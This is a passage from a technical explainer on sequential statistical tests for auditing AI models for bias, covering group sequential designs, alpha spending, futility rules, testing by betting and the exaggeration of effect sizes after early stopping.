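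Pairing removes most of this problem, because pairs with different answers should split evenly between the two groups if the names make no difference, whatever the acceptance rate. In the earlier example, where 5.8% of pairs disagree, a gap of 2 points means that 67% of the disagreeing pairs favour the same group. Testing 50% against 67% takes about 31 disagreeing pairs on average if the bias is real. That is about 540 pairs in total, not counting overshoot, compared with 890 in the fixed design.

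The auditor still has to guess how often pairs disagree to translate the gap into a share of disagreeing pairs. If 20% of pairs disagree, the same 2-point gap means only 55% of the disagreeing pairs favour one group. A test of 50% against 67% has its dividing line at about 59%, so it would usually clear the system despite this gap. A pilot can estimate how often pairs disagree. Generalised likelihood ratios estimate the unknown rates from the data as they arrive, so the auditor doesn't have to fix them in advance.

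Repeating prompts raises the false positive rate here too, because answers to the same prompt are correlated. The auditor can treat all the answers to one prompt as a single observation, but the likelihood ratio must then account for how much the model's preference varies between prompts.

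## How can a few planned looks share one false positive rate?

Wald's test checks the total after every query and has no fixed end. Many audits cannot work that way, for example because people score the answers in batches or the provider grants a fixed number of queries. A group sequential design suits these audits better. The auditor sets a maximum number of queries, divides it into batches, and analyses all the data so far after each batch. The auditor reports bias as soon as the test statistic Z reaches the threshold for that look. The thresholds are strict enough to keep the false positive rate over all the looks at 5%.

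These designs come from clinical trials. According to the University of Washington lecture slides *Interim Monitoring* (2023), an outside committee typically meets once or twice a year to decide whether a trial should continue. An audit with five batches has the same structure but may take only a day.

### Constant and falling thresholds

Pocock's correction uses the same threshold at every look. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that starts very high and falls as the data accumulate. The table gives the University of Washington's values of Z for five equally spaced looks in a one-sided test at 2.5%. A two-sided test at 5% uses the same values in both directions. A single analysis would need a Z of 1.960.

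| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 4.562 |
| 2 | 2.413 | 3.226 |
| 3 | 2.413 | 2.634 |
| 4 | 2.413 | 2.281 |
| 5 | 2.413 | 2.040 |

For a one-sided test at 5%, as in the running example, Pocock's constant is 2.122 instead of the usual 1.645.

The O'Brien-Fleming values in the table require the model's picks for A to exceed half by the same number at every look. With five batches of 800 queries, that number is about 65, whether the auditor has sent 800 queries or 4,000. Pocock's constant requires an excess of about 34 picks at the first look and 76 at the last.

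Pocock's threshold makes it easier to stop early, but an audit that runs to the end faces a high threshold, like the one that left the lymphoma trial inconclusive. According to the University of Washington slides, Pocock himself recommends against his procedure. *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025) reports that O'Brien-Fleming spending is the most common choice for trials with a single outcome, because a trial that stops early has less information about benefits and risks and should show a large effect to compensate.

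An auditor without special software can use a rule that goes back to Haybittle and Peto. Each interim look tests at 0.1%, and the last look uses what remains of the overall rate. With four interim looks and an overall rate of 5%, the last look tests at 4.6%. The levels add up to 5%, so the overall false positive rate cannot exceed that, whenever the looks take place. However, the threshold drops abruptly at the last look, from 3.09 to 1.68 in this case. An audit could therefore report no bias at the fourth look and then report bias at the fifth, even though the evidence for it had weakened.

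### Spending functions

The original thresholds of Pocock and of O'Brien and Fleming assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed that requirement. Their method sets how much of the false positive rate may be used up by each point in the audit, then derives the thresholds from that. The spending function α(t) gives this amount, where t is the share of the planned information collected so far, and rises from 0 to the full α at t = 1. With independent answers, t is the share of the maximum number of queries. If the auditor repeats each prompt equally often, t is the share of prompts.

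Two functions give thresholds close to the original ones:

Pocock type: α(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien-Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(zα/2/√t)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and zα/2 is 1.960 when α is 0.05. The second formula is for a one-sided test. For a two-sided test, *A studentized permutation test in group sequential designs* (2024) uses 4 − 4Φ(zα/4/√t), which gives each direction half of α.

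The next table applies both functions to a one-sided test at 5% with five equal batches.

| Look | Pocock type, total spent | Pocock type, threshold for Z | O'Brien-Fleming type, total spent | O'Brien-Fleming type, threshold for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0148 | 2.18 | 0.00001 | 4.23 |
| 2 | 0.0262 | 2.14 | 0.0019 | 2.89 |
| 3 | 0.0354 | 2.11 | 0.0114 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 0.0432 | 2.09 | 0.0284 | 1.96 |
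| 5 | 0.0500 | 2.07 | 0.0500 | 1.74 |

To see where the thresholds come from, take the Pocock type. At the first look the audit may spend 0.0148, and a neutral model produces a Z above 2.18 with that probability. By the second look the total may rise to 0.0262, which leaves 0.0114 for audits that cross for the first time there. The threshold c₂ therefore has to satisfy:

P(Z₁ < 2.18 and Z₂ ≥ c₂) = 0.0114

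The threshold for the second look is 2.14. A neutral model would exceed it at that look in 1.6% of all audits if none stopped early, but in nearly 0.5% of all audits it would also have crossed the first threshold, so those audits have already stopped. If the auditor ignored this overlap and tested at 0.0114, the threshold would be 2.28. Software computes later thresholds in the same way, integrating over all earlier looks.

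Each threshold depends only on the looks up to that point, so the schedule can change during the audit. Suppose the auditor planned a third look after 2,400 of 4,000 queries but moves it to 2,000 because a rate limit has slowed the work. The O'Brien-Fleming-type function allows a cumulative false positive rate of 0.0056 at t = 0.5, and the auditor calculates the new threshold from that figure. If the audit has to end early for reasons unrelated to the results, the last look can use all of the false positive rate that remains.

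The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, described in the University of Washington slides, needed this flexibility. It tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, and its planners expected 425 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests. After 48 events, the committee realised the total would be nearer 300, so it set t to 0.16 and got a threshold of 2.97. The test statistic was 3.22, but in the direction of harm, with 35 of the 48 events among patients taking the drugs. The investigators had been so sure of a benefit that they proposed a one-sided test. An auditor who looks only for favouritism towards A could make a similar mistake, but can avoid it by adding a lower threshold for favouritism towards B, with its own share of α.

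The calculation assumes that the results so far do not influence the timing of the looks. A course page from the University of Athens gives an example where a trial's committee adds a look at 75% of the data after seeing the results at 50%. The software recalculates the thresholds, and the final p-value threshold falls from 0.0161 to 0.0124. The guarantee on the false positive rate holds if the committee added the look because its calendar changed, but not if it added the look because the treatment seemed close to significance.

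### What five looks cost and save

An audit with several looks has a higher final threshold than a fixed design, so it needs a larger maximum sample size to keep the same power. The table shows this for the running example, with a power of 0.80 at a true rate of 52% and the thresholds from the previous table. All averages are approximate.

| | Fixed design | Pocock type | O'Brien-Fleming type |
|---|---|---|---|
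| Maximum number of queries | 3,862 | 4,700 | 4,000 |
| Average if the model picks A 55% of the time | 3,862 | 1,130 | 1,640 |
| Average if the model picks A 52% of the time | 3,862 | 3,000 | 3,120 |
| Average if the model picks A 50% of the time | 3,862 | 4,590 | 3,970 |

For a small bias, the O'Brien-Fleming type is the better choice. Its maximum number of queries is less than 4% above the fixed design's, compared with about 22% for the Pocock type, and if the true rate is 52%, it takes only about 120 more queries on average than the Pocock type. The Pocock type has a clear advantage when the bias is much larger than the auditor planned for. But a large bias takes few queries to detect with either type, so the auditor loses little by stopping later.

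The University of Athens figures show the same pattern for a two-sided test at 5% with a power of 0.90. The maximum sample size rises by 21% with Pocock's thresholds and 3% with O'Brien and Fleming's. (The page calls the 21% an increase in the expected size, but it applies to the maximum.) The probabilities of stopping at each look imply that, when the effect is real, the average saving is 31% with Pocock's thresholds and 25% with O'Brien and Fleming's.

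Companies that test changes to their products face a similar choice. Spotify runs more than 10,000 experiments each year, and most last about as long as planned. Spotify's *What is Alpha Spending?* explains that the company therefore values power at the final analysis more than the chance to stop early.

More looks reduce the average sample size, but each additional one helps less. Jennison (2024), in *Group Sequential Designs and Sample Size Re-estimation*, calculated the lowest possible average size for designs that can also stop early when there is no effect. He averaged the cases with and without the effect and allowed a maximum size 5% above that of the fixed design. The average was 75% of the fixed size with two looks, 65% with five, 62% with ten and 61% with twenty. Weigl and Ponocny (2020), in *Group Sequential Designs Applied in Psychological Research*, found that two or three looks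 are usual in psychology and medicine. A look in an audit requires little more than running a script if the scoring is automatic, so five or ten is reasonable.

### Stopping when bias has become unlikely

In the table above, auditing a neutral model takes more queries on average than in the fixed design, because the audit can stop early only to report bias. Wald's test takes about 1,680 queries on average for such a model. To save queries on neutral models, the auditor needs a second rule that ends the audit when it has little chance of reporting bias. Clinical statisticians call this stopping for futility.

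The power lost to such a rule depends heavily on when the auditor applies it. Suppose the auditor uses the O'Brien-Fleming-type design and stops at the third look, after 2,400 queries, if the model has picked A no more than half the time. About half of the audits of neutral models end there, which lowers the average length for a neutral model from 3,970 queries to about 3,170. The biased model meets this condition in only 2.5% of audits, and few of those would have ended in a finding of bias, so power falls by less than half a percentage point. If the auditor applies the same rule at the first look, after 800 queries, the average for a neutral model falls to about 2,400, but power drops from 0.80 to about 0.73.

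Jennison describes a more systematic approach, which divides the probability of missing a bias among the looks, as is done with the false positive rate. A second function specifies how much of the 20% the audit may have used by each look. At the first look, the auditor sets the lower threshold so that the 52% model falls below it with the permitted probability. The auditor sets later lower thresholds the same way, counting only audits that have not yet stopped. The maximum number of queries is chosen so that the upper and lower thresholds meet at the last look, which forces a verdict.

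A futility rule also prevents some false positives, because it ends audits of neutral models that might later have crossed the upper threshold by chance. The rule at the first look lowers the false positive rate from 5% to about 4.3%. The auditor can use the difference to lower the upper thresholds, but must then obey the futility rule (making it a "binding" rule), because continuing despite it can raise the false positive rate above 5%.

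With a non-binding futility rule, the auditor calculates the upper thresholds as if the rule didn't exist, and can therefore ignore it without risking extra false positives. A non-binding rule needs a slightly larger sample than a binding one, according to *Introduction to group sequential designs*, part of the manual for the statistics program Stata. For the rule at the third look, the difference is close to zero because the rule prevents hardly any false positives. A non-binding rule is usually the better choice for an audit, since a customer complaint or a leaked document may give the auditor a good reason to continue after an unpromising start.

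The choice of schedule can decide whether a study continues. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* replanned a real trial of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in several ways. The O'Brien-Fleming version needed 702 patients and the Pocock version 838. Both versions used the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly patients in the two groups relapsed or died, with 1 meaning no difference. At the second look, the O'Brien-Fleming version had a ratio of 0.87, just under its futility limit of 0.88, so it would have continued. The Pocock version had a ratio of 0.88, above its limit of 0.85, so it would have stopped.

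### An application to 206 AI models

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock spending to evaluating AI models. It used recorded answers from 206 vision-language models, which respond to images as well as text, on six tests with about 14,400 questions in total. The analysis started with 600 questions and added 100 at a time.

Their main result is an 80% reduction in computation if the user accepts a 95% interval of ±2.5 percentage points around a model's score. An interval of ±2 points took about 30% of the questions, and one of ±1.5 points took about half. These savings come mainly from accepting less precision. A user who knew in advance that ±2.5 points was enough could have chosen a smaller fixed sample, although the sequential method finds the right size for each model. An interval of ±2.5 points is too wide for an audit of subtle bias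 because it cannot distinguish a rate of 52% from 50%.

A second rule stopped when additional questions had little effect on the width of the interval. It used 44% less computation and made the interval only 0.132 points wider on each side. Cutting a simple random sample by 44% would widen the interval by about a third. The interval widened so little here because the overall score weights the six tests equally and most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller, more variable ones, so extra questions from the largest test do little to reduce it. This result depends on how the benchmark is built, and an auditor sending new, independent queries should not expect it.

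The comparisons between models are closer to a bias audit. Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs from the 50 best models and stopped each comparison when the difference became significant. Pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed at most 40% of the questions, while pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of them. The sequential method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. But it could use up to twelve times as many questions on a difficult pair, so these figures do not show that it is more efficient per question.

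Arviv and colleagues also write that "a user can stop for any reason" and the statistical guarantees will still hold. This is true of the false positive rate, as long as the user reports a difference only if the statistic has crossed the threshold at a planned look. Stopping early for lack of money or interest is equivalent to using a non-binding futility rule. It removes later chances to cross the threshold, so it cannot create a false positive.

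Pocock's method requires the number of looks in advance, as the paper states, so its guarantee on false positives does not cover every decision about when to stop. An auditor who planned five looks cannot add a sixth because the result is nearly significant, or test between two planned looks because the count has suddenly risen. The guarantee also does not cover missed biases, since an audit that ends early has less power to detect them.

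### Unplanned extensions

Sometimes an auditor wants more queries than the plan allows. Suppose the O'Brien-Fleming-type audit has reached its fourth look and the model has picked A 1,645 times in 3,200 queries. The threshold at this look is 1,656, so the audit continues. One batch of 800 queries remains, and the auditor will report bias if the total reaches 2,056, which takes 411 more picks for A. A model that picks A 52% of the time would produce that many in only about 65% of cases. A sponsor offers to pay for 2,400 more queries instead of 800.

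If the auditor simply sends them and applies the old final threshold for Z to all 5,600 answers, the 5% guarantee no longer holds, because the size of the last batch depends on the results. The conditional error principle, which Hans-Helge Müller and Helmut Schäfer set out in a general form in 2001, makes the extension possible:

1. Before sending any new queries, calculate the probability that a neutral model would still reach a verdict of bias under the original plan, given the data so far. Here it is the probability of at least 411 picks for A in 800 queries, which is about 23%. This is the conditional error.
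2. Design any new test for the rest of the audit whose false positive rate is at most 23%, using only new answers.
3. Report bias if the new test does.

The auditor needs at least 1,219 picks for A in the 2,400 new queries. The biased model reaches that number in about 89% of cases, up from 65% under the original plan. The new test could also have several looks, as long as their combined false positive rate stays within the 23%.

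The false positive rate of 23% applies only to audits that have already come close to the threshold. Averaged over all possible outcomes by the fourth look, including verdicts already reached, the original plan's conditional error rate equals its overall rate of 5%. Replacing the rest of the plan cannot raise that average if, whatever the data so far, the new test is no more likely to flag a neutral model as biased. The auditor may therefore base the decision to extend on the interim results, the budget or anything else known at the time.

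The principle cannot be used to extend an audit that has already finished. After the fifth look, an audit that has not reached its threshold has no remaining chance of reporting bias under the original plan, so its conditional error is 0. Anyone who wants to continue has to start a new audit and account for the first attempt in the new audit's false positive rate.

Combination tests, which Jennison's lecture covers in detail, offer a similar freedom if the auditor plans for it. The auditor calculates separate values of Z from the data before and after the change, and adds them with weights fixed before the first query. The test keeps its false positive rate even if the second part is larger than planned. However, each answer in an enlarged second part then counts for less than an answer in the first, as in the example above, where 2,400 new answers have only the weight meant for 800.

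This unequal weighting wastes data, which is why Jennison argues against relying on extensions. His work with Bruce Turnbull found that ordinary group sequential designs achieve almost all the possible efficiency, while some designs that start with a small sample and extend it are quite inefficient. An auditor who might be able to pay for 5,600 queries should therefore set that as the maximum from the start and end the audit early if the results cross a threshold.

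## Can the auditor look after every query and stop at any time?

In a group sequential design, the auditor must choose the maximum number of queries in advance and cannot extend the audit after the last planned look. Testing by betting removes both restrictions. The auditor can check the results after every query, stop for any reason and resume later, and the false positive rate still cannot exceed 5%. This flexibility reduces power, so the audit needs a larger query budget to be equally likely to detect a bias.

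### A bet against the model

A sceptic suspects that the model favours company A. She starts with $1 and, before each answer arrives, stakes part of her money on A at even odds. If the model is neutral, she is as likely to win the stake as to lose it, so her expected wealth after the answer equals her wealth before it. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. She can change her stake every time and quit whenever she likes, but as long as she never bets more than she has, no strategy gives her an expected wealth above $1.

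This limits how often she can get rich. Suppose she quits as soon as she has $20. If that happened in more than 5% of audits of a neutral model, her expected wealth would be more than $1 (5% of $20), even if she lost everything in the other audits. That is impossible in a fair game that she starts with $1. By the same argument, the probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α when the model is neutral. Jean Ville published this result in 1939, and it is now known as Ville's inequality. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) points out that it came several years before Wald's test.

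The auditor acts as the sceptic and reports bias when her wealth reaches $20. The inequality covers the whole game, so it holds whether she looks once or after every query. Her wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 no matter when she stops.

If the sceptic always stakes 4% of her wealth, each pick of A multiplies it by 1.04 and each pick of B by 0.96. These are the same factors as in Wald's test of 50% against 52%, so her wealth in dollars equals the likelihood ratio. After 1,000 queries with 520 picks of A, she has $2.23. Unlike an auditor using an ordinary test, she can keep playing without raising the false positive rate.

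If the model picks A 52% of the time, the logarithm of the sceptic's wealth rises by 0.00080 per query on average. It has to reach ln 20, or 3.00, which takes about 3,744 queries on average. The SPRT takes only 2,382. It saves about 280 queries by reporting bias at a likelihood ratio of 16 instead of 20, and the other 1,080 or so by having a lower boundary at which it gives up. It wrongly clears the biased model in 20% of audits, when the early answers happen to favour B. The sceptic continues those audits until her wealth recovers, so her power approaches 1 as the number of queries grows, while the SPRT's stays at 0.80.

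An audit of a neutral model has no natural stopping point. A sceptic who starts with $1 and stakes 4% of her money on every answer will typically have less than 5 cents left after 3,862 queries. Her average wealth over many such audits is still $1, because a few lucky runs make up for the losses. She can stop when the money runs low, but she cannot conclude from her losses that the model is unbiased.

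### How much to stake

The best stake depends on the size of the bias. If the model picks A at rate p and the sceptic stakes a share λ of her wealth each time, the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by:

p ln(1 + λ) + (1 − p) ln(1 − λ)

This is largest when λ = 2p − 1, which is 4% for a rate of 52%. The table shows the average number of queries she needs to reach $20.

| Stake | True rate 51% | True rate 52% | True rate 55% |
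|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15,000 | 5,000 | 1,660 |
| 4% | no growth | 3,740 | 940 |
| 10% | wealth shrinks | wealth shrinks | 600 |

Staking too much is worse than staking too little. A stake of 10% corresponds to testing 50% against 55%, so, as with the SPRT, the sceptic loses money in the long run unless the model picks A more than 52.5% of the time. The size of the stake does not affect the false positive rate, because any bet on a neutral model is fair.

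An auditor who doesn't know the size of the bias can hedge. Suppose she divides her dollar equally among three games with stakes of 2%, 4% and 10%. Her total wealth is always at least a third of what she would have had by playing the whole dollar at the best of the three stakes, so she reaches $20 no later than that stake would have reached $60. This takes at most about 5,100 queries on average at a rate of 52% and 820 at 55%. Spreading the dollar evenly over all possible rates from 0 to 100% takes more queries, about 8,500 at a rate of 52%, because most of the money is bet on biases far larger than the real one.

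### Learning the stake from earlier answers

Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake as the answers come in. Their test compares two groups. At each step the auditor gets one output for each, Y₀ and Y₁, which can be a decision (1 for yes, 0 for no) or a score in between. The auditor's wealth is then multiplied by:

1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁)

A positive stake is a bet that the system favours group 0, and a negative stake is a bet that it favours group 1, so the same test can find bias in either direction. The wealth does not change when both groups get the same decision.

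This payoff also avoids the SPRT's problem with unknown base rates, because the expected difference is zero whenever the two rates are equal. If the rates are 50% and 52% and the auditor uses the best stake, the test takes about 15,000 queries on average. With matched pairs of which 5.8% disagree, detecting the same gap takes about 850 pairs.

The stake starts at 0 and changes by a rule called the online Newton step. With gᵢ for the difference Y₀ − Y₁ at step i, the rule is:

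λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + [2/(2 − ln 3)] × zₜ₋₁/(1 + z₁² + … + zₜ₋₁²), where zᵢ = gᵢ/(1 + λᵢgᵢ)

The auditor limits the result to between −0.5 and 0.5. Each new difference moves the stake towards the group that did better, and the growing denominator makes later adjustments smaller. Early stakes can change sharply. If group 0 gets a yes and the other group a no in the first pair, the stake jumps from 0 to 0.5. If the second pair goes the other way, the auditor loses half her wealth and the stake falls to −0.24.

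The paper prints this rule with two wrong signs. It subtracts the previous stake instead of adding it, and the denominator of zᵢ has 1 − λᵢgᵢ instead of 1 + λᵢgᵢ. If an auditor copied the printed version, the stakes would keep switching sides instead of settling on one. The false positive rate would still be at most 5%, because the stakes depend only on past answers, but the test would lose most of its power.

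Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected number of steps until the test detects a gap is at most of the order:

(1/gap²) × log(1/(α × gap²))

The first factor is the inverse-square law. Within the logarithm, 1/α comes from the threshold and 1/gap² comes from having to learn the stake. Halving a gap from 2 points to 1 therefore multiplies the expression by about 4.5, instead of the 4 that the inverse-square law alone would give. The formula shows how the number of pairs grows as the gap shrinks, but it is no use for deciding how many pairs to plan for, because the constants in the proof would give 3.2 million for a gap of 2 points.

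### What makes each bet fair

The guarantee requires each bet to be fair given all earlier answers, and repeating prompts can break this requirement. Suppose a model has no overall preference but leans strongly towards A on some prompts and B on others. If the auditor sends each prompt ten times in a row, a betting rule that adapts to past answers will bet on the lean after a few repetitions and win money on the rest. The auditor's wealth could then reach $20 even though the model is neutral overall. The auditor should therefore collect all the answers to a prompt before placing a single bet on their average.

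The auditor may also have to use records that someone else collected for another purpose. If a region has 25% of all applicants but supplies only 5% of the records, each of its records has to count five times. Chugg and colleagues adapt the payoff by weighting the outputs and shrinking the bet so that the wealth cannot become negative. Their bound on the number of steps grows with the square of the largest weight, so an audit takes longer when the records are very uneven.

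### When the budget runs out

An auditor who stops at 3,862 queries without reaching $20 has used only part of the permitted false positive rate. With a constant stake of 4%, about 3.3% of audits of a neutral model reach $20 by then. Chugg and colleagues use the rest in a randomised last step. The auditor draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and reports bias if her wealth is at least U/α. If she had $10, she would report bias with probability one half.

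In the running example, this step raises the power at 3,862 queries from about 0.66 to 0.72. The auditor can take it only once, so Chugg and colleagues advise waiting if more data may arrive. The step also allows two auditors with identical data to reach different verdicts, which would be hard to defend in a dispute with the audited company. A public draw would at least prevent the auditor from redrawing until she gets the number she wants.

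### Comparison with repeated permutation tests

Chugg and colleagues compared their method with the permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and checks how often the shuffled data show a gap as large as the real one. It is designed for a sample size fixed in advance, so they tried two ways of repeating it after every batch. One used the full α each time. The other corrected for the repeated looks by starting at α/2 and halving the level after every batch.

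The data included credit default records, where the gap in the model's predictions was 3.4 points, and census records, where it was 9 points. To measure false positives, the researchers created a fair version of each model by adding the gap to the predictions for the disadvantaged group. They ran each test 300 times per setting.

The uncorrected permutation test was occasionally faster than betting, but only with a false positive rate above 50%. Betting's false positive rate stayed within the permitted limit throughout. The corrected permutation test stopped later than betting in nearly all settings. These results are good evidence against the uncorrected test, but the corrected test is a weak baseline because its thresholds tighten so quickly. Chugg and colleagues did not compare betting with other sequential tests, so their results don't show whether it is better than a group sequential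 design.

### Systems that change during the audit

A provider may update the model during the audit, or the mix of applicants may change. The betting test needs no modification in either case. The null hypothesis becomes "the gap is zero at every step", and under that hypothesis each bet is still fair, even if the acceptance rate rises and falls for both groups together.

If a gap appears partway through the audit and persists, the test will eventually detect it. The bound on the expected number of steps increases by roughly the number of steps before the gap appeared. A temporary gap may escape detection if it ends before the wealth reaches the threshold.

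In one experiment, Chugg and colleagues used a fair model for the first 400 steps and then switched to an unfair one. All the methods took longer to detect the bias, but betting still did better than the corrected permutation test. The permutation test also lost its guarantee on false positives, and its false positive rate was sometimes above 10%, the highest alpha they used. Shuffling is valid only if the order of the data doesn't matter, and the order does matter if the system changes.

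A constant stake is a poor choice if the bias may start late. Suppose the model in the running example is neutral for 3,862 queries and then starts picking A 52% of the time. By the time the bias starts, a sceptic who stakes 4% each time has lost most of her dollar. She then needs about 7,600 more queries on average to reach $20, twice as many as she would need with a fresh dollar. A stake that adapts to the answers should lose less, because it stays closer to zero while the model is neutral.

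An auditor who finds bias after an update can conclude only that the system was biased at some time during the audit, not that the current version is.

### Uses on language models

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) uses betting to check whether the model now in use still behaves like the version a regulator approved. The test sends the same prompts to both versions, and a scoring program rates each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained on earlier batches, sets the bets on the next scores. Because the network can learn any pattern in the scores, the test can detect changes that leave the average the same, such as a model becoming more toxic on some prompts and less toxic on others.

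The auditor can also allow a tolerance ε for small changes. The test then divides the wealth by e^ε after every prompt, so the wealth grows only if the difference is large enough to offset the division.

To test the method, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models in stages, producing ten altered versions of each. With an alpha of 5% and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect the more heavily altered versions. When they compared Llama 3 with a model that translates much better, the test nearly always found the difference within 100 prompts.

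The false positive rate stayed below 5% for all three original models. With only 24 runs per model, that is at most one false alarm each, so confidence in the test's false positive rate rests mainly on Ville's inequality rather than on the experiment. Richter and colleagues note that the test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which alter the answers to only a few special prompts.

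Zhang and colleagues, whose SPRT results appeared earlier, also tried a betting test. Their audit, IRIS, requests random digits or coin flips from a service, because models differ in the patterns of their supposedly random answers. In the simulations, a reseller diverted 30% of requests to another model. The betting test took about 28 queries on average when the substitute was a different size of the same model, and about 68 when it was a distinct model. It detected each substitute in more than 99% of audits.

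In the hard case, the reseller diverted requests to the same model at a slightly different temperature. The test reached a verdict within the 200-query limit in only about 1% of audits. Zhang and colleagues partly intended this, because they do not regard a change of temperature as fraud.

The betting test flagged 0.45% of honest services, compared with 2.35% for the SPRT. Zhang and colleagues still chose a fixed number of queries for IRIS, so that a client can know the price and dispute the plan before the audit begins.

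Betting also works when the set of prompts is finite. In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use it to decide whether any of several edited versions of a program is better than the current one on a fixed list of tasks. They go through the tasks in random order and stop once they can identify a better version or conclude that none is better. If the budget runs out first, the result is "undecided".

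One form of the method predicts each score from earlier rounds and bets only on the prediction errors. Good predictions leave less random variation, so the test finishes sooner. Bad predictions waste queries but cannot cause extra false positives, as long as the tester sets the predictions before drawing the random order. In six series of rounds in which a model rewrote its own instructions, this form reached the right verdict in every round after reading 19.4% of the scores on average. An auditor who repeats the same set of prompts on every new version of a model could save queries in the same way.

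### The price compared with planned looks

In the most direct comparison, Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a clinical trial with two groups, a yes-or-no outcome and 20 equally spaced looks. With a false positive rate of 2.5%, a group sequential design had 86.1% power and betting had 72.3%. When the treatment worked, trials averaged roughly 140 patients per group under both methods. But under continuous monitoring, betting had more power than the group sequential design.

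Comparisons with fixed designs show a similar loss. In an example in *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), the fixed test had a power of 0.95 with 2,676 observations, while the test that allows stopping at any time had a power of 0.73. The second test finished much sooner when the effect was larger than planned. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) reports that such tests need a larger maximum sample than fixed tests for the same power, but their average sample is no larger and sometimes smaller.

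*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) reports the largest loss of power. For an effect that the fixed test detected with a power of 0.90, an e-process had a power of only 0.44. The paper also reports that existing methods often need nearly twice the sample to match a fixed test. The size of the loss seems to depend on how well the bets suit the effect. In the running example, a fixed design needs 5,349 queries for a power of 0.90, and a sceptic who stakes the ideal 4% has a power of about 0.80 after the same number. The paper's own method predicts during the test what the fixed test would decide. It reached a power of 0.91 with a maximum sample only about 2% larger than the fixed test's, but unlike the sceptic's method, it requires the auditor to set that maximum in advance.

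An auditor who can commit to a maximum number of queries can look after every query with few extra queries, even without betting. Suppose she reports bias as soon as the picks for A exceed half of the queries so far by a fixed threshold. A neutral model that reaches the threshold is equally likely to finish above or below it, so the probability of ever reaching it is twice the probability of finishing above it. To keep the false positive rate at 5%, the auditor chooses a threshold that a neutral model exceeds at the end in only 2.5% of audits. For a power of 0.80, she needs a maximum of about 4,140 queries and a threshold of 63 picks above half.

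The table compares this rule with the earlier designs. All have a power of 0.80 at a true rate of 52%, and the sceptic stakes 4%.

| Design | Maximum number of queries | Average if the true rate is 52% | Average if the true rate is 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3,862 | 3,862 | 3,862 |
| Five looks, O'Brien-Fleming type | 4,000 | 3,120 | 1,640 |
| A look after every query, planned maximum | 4,140 | 2,910 | 1,260 |
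| Betting | 5,400 | 3,110 | 940 |

Looking at the results after every query instead of once adds only 7% to the maximum number of queries, while betting adds 40%. Most of the increase from betting therefore comes from allowing the audit to continue without a limit. The sceptic needs these extra queries even if she stops at 5,400, because she has reserved part of the false positive rate for queries she never sends. The randomised last step would use up that reserve and reduce the maximum to about 4,800.

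Whether the right to continue is worth this drawback depends on how likely the auditor is to use it. Suppose an audit with a planned maximum ends after 4,140 queries with 2,130 picks for A, just short of the threshold. The auditor has to report that she found no bias, even if the provider offers another month of access the next day. With the same answers, the sceptic would have $4.43 and could accept the offer and continue.

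## What can be reported after an early stop, and does a Bayesian analysis change the answer?

A finding of bias usually includes an estimate of its size, such as "the model picks company A 54% of the time". Sequential tests limit how often an auditor wrongly finds bias in a neutral model, but an audit that stops when the evidence is strong still overstates the bias on average.

### How much early stops exaggerate the bias

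In the design with five looks, 800 queries apart, and O'Brien-Fleming-type thresholds, Z must reach 4.23 at the first look. After 800 queries, the count of picks for A from a neutral model has a standard deviation of √800/2, or 14.1. The audit stops at this look only if the model has picked A at least 400 + 4.23 × 14.1 times, which rounds up to 460, or 57.5% of the queries. Any audit that stops here reports an excess of at least 7.5 percentage points, even if the true excess is 2.

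The table extends the calculation to all five looks. The last two columns are approximate and assume a true rate of 52%.

| Look | Queries | Fewest picks for A that count as bias | Share of audits that end here | Average measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 460 (57.5%) | 0.1% | 58.0% |
| 2 | 1,600 | 858 (53.6%) | 10% | 54.2% |
| 3 | 2,400 | 1,257 (52.4%) | 27% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 3,200 | 1,656 (51.8%) | 26% | 52.2% |
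| 5, bias reported | 4,000 | 2,056 (51.4%) | 17% | 51.7% |
| 5, no bias reported | 4,000 | – | 20% | 50.9% |

Every audit that stops at the first three looks overstates the bias, because the lowest rate that stops it is above the true rate of 52%. Audits that reach the fifth look understate it on average, at 51.3%, because the audits with high counts have already ended. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2022) describes both errors in clinical trials and notes that the overestimate is generally larger the earlier the trial stops.

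They also cite researchers who consider the problem minor. The disagreement is partly about which audits to average. The mean estimate across all audits in the table is 52.2%, only 0.2 points too high. Across those that report bias, it is 52.6%. A fixed design has a milder form of the same problem because it also reports bias only when the count is high enough, and its findings of bias average 52.3%. But audits that stop at the second look exaggerate by about 2 points on average, which doubles the apparent bias.

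If you pool many audits by dividing all the picks for A by all the queries, the expected result is the true 52%, because the audits that overstate the bias are short and contribute fewer queries. Leaving those audits out as unreliable would make the pooled rate too low. Robertson and colleagues cite a similar finding that excluding clinical trials that stopped early caused substantial bias, while including them did not.

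Early stopping also distorts other measures that are correlated with the one the auditor monitors. If the model rates both offers as well as choosing one, an auditor who stops early because of the choices will probably overstate the difference in ratings too.

### Adjusted estimates

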